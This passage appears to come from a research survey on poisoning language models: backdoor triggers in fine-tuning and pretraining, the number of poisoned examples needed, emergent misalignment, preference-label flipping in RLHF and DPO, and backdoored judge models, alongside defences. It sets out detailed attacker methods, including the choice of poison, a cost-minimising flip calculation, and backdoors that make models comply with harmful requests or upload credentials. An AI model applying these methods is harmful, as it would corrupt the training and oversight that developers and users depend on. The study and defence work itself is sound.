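The researchers fine-tuned Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half of the datasets dealt with sentiment and half with toxic language. They put poisoned examples into five of the ten, then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, using negative texts with the phrase inserted.

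The study compared two kinds of poisoned examples. Wrong-label examples were negative texts that contained the trigger phrase but were labelled positive. Correct-label (clean-label) examples were positive texts that contained the phrase and were labelled positive.

The researchers chose the texts by analysing a simple classifier that counts phrases. For a positive label, the gradient on the trigger phrase's weight is (*p* − 1) multiplied by the number of times the phrase occurs, where *p* is the probability the model gives to "positive". A text with three mentions and a *p* of 0.1 produces a gradient of −2.7, compared with −0.1 for a text with one mention and a *p* of 0.9. The best poison therefore repeats the phrase in a text that the model rates as negative. Correct-label poison can't be very negative because its positive label has to be true, so the researchers ended up with texts that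 were only just positive.

With 100 wrong-label examples, about 2% of the dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the test texts. With correct-label examples, it misclassified 55.6% after training on 100, 71.6% on 200 and 77.6% on 400. Fewer than 100 didn't work well. Checking every label by hand would therefore have forced the attacker to use more examples, but wouldn't have stopped the attack. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary test data.

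An attacker who can also choose the trigger may need fewer examples. In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the model's own gradients to search for an effective trigger, then poisoned 40 examples, about 1% of the data, without changing their labels. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly identified 96.1% of negative film reviews after clean fine-tuning, but only 2.9% of those containing the trigger after poisoning. Forty examples with a simpler trigger from earlier work were enough to work against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but had no visible effect on the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5.

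### Effects on tasks that were not poisoned

All thirteen test tasks in the sentiment experiment were new to the model, and included detecting insults and hate speech as well as judging product reviews. The model had learned to associate the phrase with a positive verdict on tasks well beyond those in the poisoned datasets.

Wan and colleagues then tried to make a model fail at any task whenever the trigger phrase appeared. They used 756 training tasks and 119 unseen test tasks, and gave the poisoned examples a response that repeated the phrase. Across their settings, scores on the unseen tasks fell by an average of 39.3 points when the phrase was in the input. Even the clean model lost 8.1 points, because inserting a new name can make the reference answer wrong. The poisoned model often didn't repeat the phrase as it had been trained to. It tended to produce fragments averaging two characters,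 while the clean model's responses averaged 27.

With the total fixed at 756 poisoned examples, the damage depended on how many tasks the researchers spread them over. When all the examples were in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than for the clean model. With 18 tasks, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs, and with 36 tasks it was always between 42.9 and 46.0. A contributor who can add examples to only a small part of a dataset may therefore do much less damage than someone who can spread the same number throughout it.

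### Two defences and their costs

Wan and colleagues used the high loss that wrong labels produce to find poisoned examples. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the poisoned sentiment data for two epochs (passes through the dataset), discarded the examples with the highest loss, and trained a new model on the rest. To remove 50 of the 100 poisoned examples, they had to discard 6.3% of the dataset, or about 315 examples, of which about 265 were correctly labelled.

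Their other defence was to limit training, because the model learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary tasks. A developer can stop training early, or keep the full ten epochs and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

| Defence | Negative texts with the phrase called positive | Fall in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Discard the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
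| Stop after two epochs instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

The loss filter's effectiveness depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. After six epochs the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and their losses had dropped. Removing half of them would then have meant discarding 53.2% of the dataset, compared with 22.4% using a model with no fine-tuning. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no direct way to find the best moment, and filtering reduces the model's accuracy whether or not anyone has attacked.

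### 250 documents in pretraining

Most early studies reported poison as a percentage. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters, beginning with pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing the trigger followed by gibberish. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

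The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

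In these runs, though, the larger models also had more clean text. If larger models learn from fewer examples, this could have offset the dilution from the extra text. The runs on half and double the text are a better test because they vary the amount of clean data fourfold while keeping the model the same size, and they gave the same result.

The researchers also resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for one update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

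### The same test in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the researchers used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The attacker wanted it to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Each dataset contained harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with the trigger and harmful answers, and an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were answered with refusals.

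Datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with five training runs for each setting. The hundredfold increase in data made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One model the researchers examined closely was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally on all harmful requests without the trigger, and on 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger.

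Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−*k*), with *k* = 0.86^β,

where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each extra poisoned example shrinks *k* by 14%, and the success rate rises as *k* approaches zero. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives the following numbers.

| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned examples needed | Share of the dataset |
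|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.034% |

The number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the dataset, but extremely slowly. The formula is only a rough guide. It can't give a success rate above 86%, although one model reached 96%, and the researchers warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Teaching it to comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it had for Llama. Teaching it to answer in German took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

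The learning rate mattered more than the extra data. On datasets of 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor from 90 to 20. The developer normally chooses the learning rate, so an attacker can't know in advance exactly how many examples will be enough.

The Llama experiment is limited because the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, whereas a real safety dataset might contain thousands of refusals. The data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, and there is little reason to expect those to counteract the poison. The German experiment is more convincing because every clean example showed the model answering a question in English, and adding more of them still didn't protect it.

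Comparing the poisoned model with one fine-tuned on clean data could even have reassured the developer, because the poisoned model did better on easy science questions. It answered 75 of 100 correctly, against 50 for the clean fine-tuned model and 95 for the original Llama. Scores fell after fine-tuning partly because the models failed to answer some questions in the multiple-choice format.

### Other behaviours need other numbers

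The experiments above implanted simple behaviours: gibberish, a change of language, or compliance in place of refusal. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) tested an even simpler one by attaching a trigger word to harmful requests and pairing them with the one-word response "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned.

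At around 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models began to answer "Sure" to nearly every harmful request that contained the trigger. This threshold was about the same for both models and all dataset sizes, which supports the constant-count claim. In 60–80% of cases, the models went on to produce a harmful answer that they had not been trained to give. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to say "Sure" at about the same threshold, but its attack success rate was almost zero because it did not continue with a harmful answer. The damage from a given number of poisoned examples therefore depended on the model's earlier training.

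When the researchers attached the trigger to harmless requests instead, the threshold rose to about 150, and the smaller Llama gave harmful answers only about 20% of the time.

More complicated behaviours can take far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent upload the user's credentials without mentioning it, while still doing the requested work, once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the number of poisoned and clean conversations separately over 161 training runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

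No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations succeeded, even when they made up almost half the dataset. Success became common at about 1,000. The share of poison did not predict which runs would succeed, so this experiment is also evidence that count matters more than share, but with a threshold many times higher than 50. Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the results. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

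The clean conversations helped the attacker, because clean examples teach the model when not to misbehave and so keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as much clean data as poison, 31 produced models that misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 successful runs with more poison than clean data.

The number of poisoned examples also fails to predict success when the poison comes in pretraining and the model goes through several later stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the unwanted behaviour was again a malicious command, and 250 documents gave a success rate of zero at every model size. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% for a model with 600 million parameters, 20.8% for one with 1.7 billion and 0.8% for one with 4 billion, even with 32 attempts at every prompt.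 These were single runs, so some of the variation may be noise, but the same number of documents does not seem to have the same effect at every model size.

The success of an attack also depends on which poisoned examples are used. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice, keeping the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Researchers usually pick poisoned examples at random, so their thresholds may overstate how many a careful attacker would need.

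These results support a narrower claim than the title of Souly and colleagues' paper. For a given behaviour, model and training procedure, adding clean data does little to dilute a backdoor, but the number of poisoned examples needed in one setting doesn't carry over to others. A developer therefore can't treat 250 as a safe limit, or assume that 250 poisoned examples will always be enough to do harm.

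### Are larger models easier to poison?

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. The researchers implanted three behaviours: answering harmful requests, expressing hostility to a particular politician, and writing insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. Only the third was a backdoor, because the other two had no trigger.

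They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score the model had before fine-tuning. According to their regression, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher for harmful answers, 0.09 higher for political hostility and 0.06 higher for insecure code. The last difference was not statistically significant. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models learned the first two behaviours less readily than smaller ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether the large Gemma 2 models were unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable.

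Every dataset in this study had 5,000 examples, so 100 poisoned examples were always 2% of the data. The results therefore can't be used to tell whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. But they support the suspicion that model size helped Souly and colleagues' attacks on the larger pretrained models.

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned almost the maximum political hostility from at most 100 examples, but neither learned to insert security flaws. Only GPT-4o mini did, to a moderate degree. Enough examples to implant one behaviour may be too few to implant another in the same model.

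Other evidence on model size is mixed. In Wan and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as vulnerable as the 770-million-parameter one. When the aim was to break every task, the 11-billion-parameter model was the most resistant. Li and colleagues compared a range of published attacks under the same conditions and found no steady trend with size. One backdoor meant to carry over from one language to another had worked almost perfectly on large models in earlier research, but it failed on every model they tested with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

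### Further training on clean data

Souly and colleagues tested whether later fine-tuning removes a backdoor by putting all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and then continuing with clean data. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning were effective if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate declined towards zero, as is common, the last updates were too small for the model to learn the backdoor. Spreading the poisoned examples throughout the dataset worked best with either learning rate schedule. Developers normally shuffle the data before training, which spreads the examples without any effort by the attacker.

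Corrective examples worked much faster than general ones. Fine-tuning versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had the German backdoor on 100 German questions answered in English brought the attack success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero. However, these examples dealt directly with the unwanted behaviour, so a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has implanted wouldn't know which corrections to write.

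Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. After a short burst of poisoned pretraining, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further pretraining on clean data soon stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so a tester would have been less likely to notice the backdoor by accident.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the backdoor survived a much more complete training process. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then fine-tuned the models on more than 140,000 clean examples for five epochs, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. This rate was no lower than after the first stage of fine-tuning.

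The 92.7% success rate came from documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, only 3.2% of prompts succeeded. The researchers suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned response pattern without correcting what the model has absorbed as fact.

Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models. How long a backdoor lasts therefore seems to depend on the model, how it learned the behaviour and what the later training contains. Clean fine-tuning may help, but it doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

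### Misbehaviour beyond the poisoned examples

Backdoored models can apply a behaviour to new tasks, as Wan and colleagues found, but the trigger still limits when it appears. Some bad training data has a wider effect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code when the user hadn't asked for it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

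Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way, so training on code alone doesn't explain the behaviour. Models fine-tuned on the same kind of insecure code didn't behave this way either when the prompts gave an innocent reason for the flaws by presenting the code as teaching material.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from bad advice in several subjects. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Most of this data was synthetic. With data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

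When researchers mixed correct and incorrect advice, the amount of misalignment depended on the fraction that was incorrect. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) also expresses the amount of bad data as a proportion, in tests on coding, finance, health and law.

Backdoors might differ because the gradients from clean examples without the trigger barely weaken them. Bad medical advice has no trigger to set it apart, so every piece of good medical advice trains the model against it. This would also explain why emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. In the *Persona Features* experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it completely in a model trained on insecure code.

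It is also less common than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task. Stopping earlier often prevented it, much as early stopping had weakened Wan and colleagues' backdoor. In experiments with medical data, early stopping kept models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases.

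Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some studies attribute it to a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model, which fine-tuning strengthens, while others point to the intent implied by the training data or to the training process itself. The outcome also varies with the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. An attacker who adds narrow, unlabelled bad examples to a dataset may therefore cause broader damage than planned, but would struggle to predict its form.

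## Flipped preferences in alignment training

In alignment training, a late stage of a model's development, developers train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, mainly to make it more helpful and less likely to cause harm. An attacker can flip these preferences without writing anything new, because the dataset already contains both responses. If the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer, swapping their labels trains the model to comply with the harmful request.

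### From votes to rewards

Most preference training relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score, called its reward, and uses the gap between two rewards to predict which response people will prefer:

*P*(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a larger gap in A's favour brings it closer to 1.

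Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 80 prefer A. The gap that best fits these votes is ln(80/20), or 1.386, because σ of that gap is 0.8. An attacker then flips some of the labels that favour A.

| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1.386 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.847 |
| 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | −0.405 |
| 60 | 20 | −1.386 |

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B 100 times and prefer A in 80 of the comparisons. If an attacker flips 30 of those 80 labels, the labels are evenly split and training favours neither response. If the attacker flips 40, the model learns to prefer B.

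Real datasets often have only one label per pair. In the public Anthropic dataset used in several of the experiments below, one person wrote each prompt and picked the better response. A single flip therefore reverses the pair's training signal, and only other, similar pairs can correct it.

### Training with and without a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on the preference pairs. Its loss for each pair is

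−ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)),

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The language model then writes its own responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model),

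where the distance measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and τ sets the penalty for moving them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the fact that the objective above has a known best solution. If π(*y*) is the probability the trained model gives to response *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability the starting model gave it, then the best solution satisfies

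*r*(*y*) = τ ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−ln σ(τ [ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]).

This loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were under the starting model.

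A small τ lets the labels move the model far. With τ at 0.1, a common setting, the reward gap of 1.386 corresponds to multiplying the odds of A over B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. After 40 flips, the best solution instead divides those odds by about 58. Training normally stops well before such extremes.

### Backdoors through human feedback

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as an annotator. The attacker writes harmful requests that end with a trigger and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The aim is to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request that includes the trigger. This attack changes prompts as well as labels, so it is not a pure label flip.

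To simulate the attack, the researchers added the trigger to randomly chosen pairs from the 42,537 in the harmlessness part of the Anthropic dataset and swapped their labels. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller model gave the harmless response the higher reward.

| Poisoned pairs | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
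|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 poisoned pairs were enough to make the reward model score the harmful response higher in most cases where the trigger was present, and ordinary tests would not have detected the problem.

The final language model was much harder to corrupt. After one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the pairs (roughly 2,100). At 4% the attack failed, even though the reward model was almost as corrupted as at 5%. Model size made no clear difference.

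A second pass of PPO lowered the threshold to 3%, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from 5% poisoned data. Poisoning only requests about murder also lowered the threshold to 3%, but that backdoor had limited effect on other topics.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF was surprisingly robust, and that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for an attacker. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. If the developer used fresh prompts for PPO, the language model would have no prompts containing the trigger to train on.

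### Choosing which preferences to flip

The 5% figure came from random flips in a two-stage process. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on DPO with the same dataset and three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). They compared random flips with more carefully selected ones.

To select the pairs, they trained a model on the clean data and calculated the difference term in the DPO loss for each pair. They then flipped the pairs with the largest differences, where the clean model most strongly favoured the chosen response. As with the security alerts, a wrong label has the most effect where the model is most confident of the right answer.

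GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' responses to 200 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data, with the trigger present.

| Poisoned pairs | Approximate number | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
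| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, 212 selected pairs did as much damage as 1,701 random ones. But the result depended on long training. After two passes, the selected pairs produced a rating of only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for 212 random pairs. A lower τ also made the poisoning more effective.

Selecting the most damaging pairs requires a copy of the dataset, the freedom to alter any pair in it, and a model like the developer's. An ordinary annotator would rarely have all three, though someone with write access to the stored dataset might. Lists of the most damaging pairs also transferred poorly between models. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, while Llama 2's had almost none in common with either.

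Attacks without a trigger needed far more flipped labels. Flipping a carefully selected 25% of the labels did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random. This is consistent with the calculation for the 100 annotators, where correct labels on similar examples counteract the wrong ones.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested filters for unusual examples. Discarding the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs. Discarding the 10% with the lowest loss removed about 60% of the poisoned pairs that had been deliberately selected, but missed most of those chosen at random.

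Both studies used a single dataset size, so they can't show whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share matters more. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) tried the same kind of backdoor on DPO and three related methods and questioned the robustness of all four.

### Why reinforcement learning withstood more flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that the two training methods have the same best solution, so in theory they should respond to flipped labels in the same way. The methods differ in how the model reaches that solution.

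DPO trains the model directly toward the harmful response in a flipped pair. Each pass through the data makes that response more likely and the refusal less likely.

In RLHF, the flipped pairs train only the reward model. The language model later generates its own responses, and the corrupted reward model can reward a harmful response only if the language model produces one. The attacker controls some of the prompts at this stage, but not the responses or their scores.

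For example, suppose the language model initially complies with 1% of triggered requests and writes one response to each prompt. With 212 poisoned prompts, a pass of PPO would produce only about two harmful responses to reward. With 2,127, it would produce about 21. DPO would train on 212 harmful responses in every pass, even with only 212 poisoned prompts.

This explanation fits the finding that more poisoned prompts and a second pass of PPO both helped the attacker. Rando and Tramèr suggest another possible reason. Human annotators often disagree, so RLHF may already tolerate a good deal of label noise. Pathmanathan and colleagues also suspect that the two-stage structure provides protection. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

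The gap between DPO and RLHF is also smaller than the figures of 0.5% and 5% suggest. When pairs were flipped at random, the attack on DPO needed about 4–5% too. Selecting which pairs to flip greatly reduced that share but did little to help the attack on RLHF. The DPO models in the table above were also trained for five passes, whereas the main PPO experiments used one.

### The smallest number of flips

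An experiment can show that 212 flips are enough, but it can't rule out that fewer would also work. Kusaka and colleagues instead calculate bounds on the smallest number of flips needed to make the reward model assign a particular set of rewards.

The attacker knows the whole dataset and can change any label, but cannot change the prompts or responses. The reward model describes each response with *n* numerical features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In the main analysis, training changes only the weights. For simplicity, the paper also assumes that labels can take any value from 0 to 1, like the share of a large group of annotators who prefer one response, and that training finds the exact best fit.

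The method starts from an attack that already works, perhaps a wasteful one, and looks for a cheaper one with the same result. Let *o*ᵢ be the original label on pair *i*, *d*ᵢ the change that the known attack makes to it, and *z*ᵢ the change in the cheaper attack. Let Φ be a table with one column per pair, listing the differences between the features of its two responses. The attacker's problem is to

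minimise Σ |*z*ᵢ|, subject to Φ*z* = Φ*d* and 0 ≤ *o*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ ≤ 1.

The first condition works because the fitted weights depend on the labels only through their product with Φ, so two sets of labels with the same product produce the same reward model. The problem is a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

For example, suppose the reward model has one feature, and four pairs have feature differences of 3, 1, 1 and 1, all in favour of the response the annotators chose. Flipping the last three labels changes the product by −3 and brings the fitted weight to zero. Flipping only the first label also changes the product by −3, so one flip has the same effect as three.

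The bounds use a vector *u*, which is what remains of the known attack *d* after removing the part that has no effect on the reward model. (Mathematically, *u* is the projection of *d* onto the row space of Φ.) No attack with the same result can cost less than

Σ *u*ᵢ² / max |*u*ᵢ|.

If adding *u* to the original labels keeps them all between 0 and 1, *u* is a valid attack, and the smallest attack needs at most Σ |*u*ᵢ| flips. In the example, *u* is (−0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the lower bound is 1 flip and the upper bound is 1.5. The true minimum is 1.

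If adding *u* pushes some labels outside the permitted range, the attacker can mix it with the original attack. The upper bound is then

Σ |(*a* *d*ᵢ + *b* *u*ᵢ)/(*a* + *b*)|,

or the cost of the original attack if that is lower. Here *a* is the furthest that any label strays outside the range, and *b* is the smallest distance between a label in the original attack and the nearer limit, 0 or 1. With one annotator per pair, every label is 0 or 1, so *b* is zero and this formula promises no saving. The attacker may still find one by solving the linear programme.

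The method needs many more preference pairs than features to reduce the number of flipped labels, because the attacker then has many ways to achieve the same effect. In tests on artificial data, the number fell once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The lower bound and Σ |*u*ᵢ| differed by a factor of three to four.

Kusaka and colleagues then applied their method to an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer responses. They trained three language models with DPO, updating all the parameters. The table shows how many fewer labels the method flipped, and how much longer the responses were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

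| Dataset | Model | Reduction in flips | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2, 7 billion | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2, 13 billion | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2, 7 billion | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
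| HH-RLHF | Llama 2, 13 billion | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features, the number of flips did not fall. On HH-RLHF, the attacks that used fewer flips were also weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini, the attacker used 30% fewer flips but lost half of the extra length. The paper doesn't compare this with simply leaving out 30% of the original flips, so some of the apparent improvement may just come from running a smaller attack. Even the reduced attack on that model used about 5,600 flips.

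### What the bounds offer a defender

If an untrusted annotator supplies *k* labels, a developer can use the lower bound to identify changes to the reward model that the annotator could not cause by flipping those labels. This can help the developer decide how many labels to accept from one person. Counting the flips in known attacks would give false reassurance, because a smaller set of flips may produce the same reward model.

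The analysis also gives a reason to prefer reward models with more features. If one model's features can express everything another's can, an attacker must flip at least as many preference labels to reach the same target on the first model.

However, the guarantee applies only to an attacker who wants to reach one exact set of rewards, and a rough approximation may do enough harm. It also assumes that the features stay fixed. If training can change them too, the attacker may need to flip far fewer labels, although Kusaka and colleagues consider their worst case too pessimistic for real training.

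Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a simpler lower bound for DPO, again for a model with fixed features. As with the security alerts, a flip replaces *p* − 1 with *p* in the gradient, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. The difference is 1 throughout training, so each flip adds a fixed vector to the total gradient. The attacker has to find a set of these vectors that cancels the clean-data gradient that would move the model away from the target. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general.

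Each vector is at most 2τ long, so the attacker needs at least *G*/(2τ) flips, where *G* is the length of the gradient the flips must cancel. With τ at 0.1 and *G* at 20, no attack with fewer than 100 flips can reach the target exactly. The loss is a sum over all pairs, so *G* normally grows with the size of the dataset. Attacks on a model's general preferences should therefore need more flips in a larger dataset, whereas the number needed for the backdoors hardly changed.

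The same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), turn this result into a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They calculate how much flipping each pair's label would change the gradient. The size of this change is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label, so the defender doesn't need to know which labels are wrong. If the attacker can flip at most *K* labels, the defender removes the *K* pairs for which a flip would change the gradient most, or gives them less weight.

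Removing correctly labelled pairs also distorts training, and the guarantee has to include this cost. Let *S* be the total impact of the removed pairs, δ the largest impact among those that remain, and *N* the number of pairs. The average gradient then differs from the one on clean data by at most

(*K*δ + *S*)/*N* + *K*δ/(*N* − *K*).

Without the defence, *K* flips can change the average gradient by at most *S*/*N*, which is never larger than the bound with the defence. The general bound therefore doesn't prove that removing the pairs is better than doing nothing. A tighter bound uses the actual distortion caused by removal, which may be small if the removed pairs resemble the rest. In experiments on three preference datasets, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs.

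### When a model does the labelling

Developers increasingly replace annotators with a judge, a language model that scores responses or chooses between them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, lists benchmarking, safety filtering and reinforcement learning among the uses of these judges. A corrupted judge can mislabel any pair in every dataset it grades, whereas a malicious annotator who labels 1% of a dataset can flip at most 1% of its labels.

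*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) implanted backdoors in judge models by poisoning their fine-tuning data. The trigger was a rare word in the response being graded. The attacker also trained a separate model to include that word in every response, so that the judge would favour that model's responses.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to give marks from 1 to 5, using 100,000 graded responses. They trained another version to choose between two responses. The table shows the results for three levels of access, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

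| What the attacker controls | Average mark, clean judge | Average mark, poisoned judge | Preferred over a rival, clean judge | Preferred over a rival, poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Text and labels | 1.35 | 2.96 | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Text, labels and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 22.5% | 95.0% |

An attacker with full control raised the average mark from 1.4 to 4.6 by poisoning 1% of the data, or about 1,000 examples. The judge gave the attacker's model the top mark 81.2% of the time.

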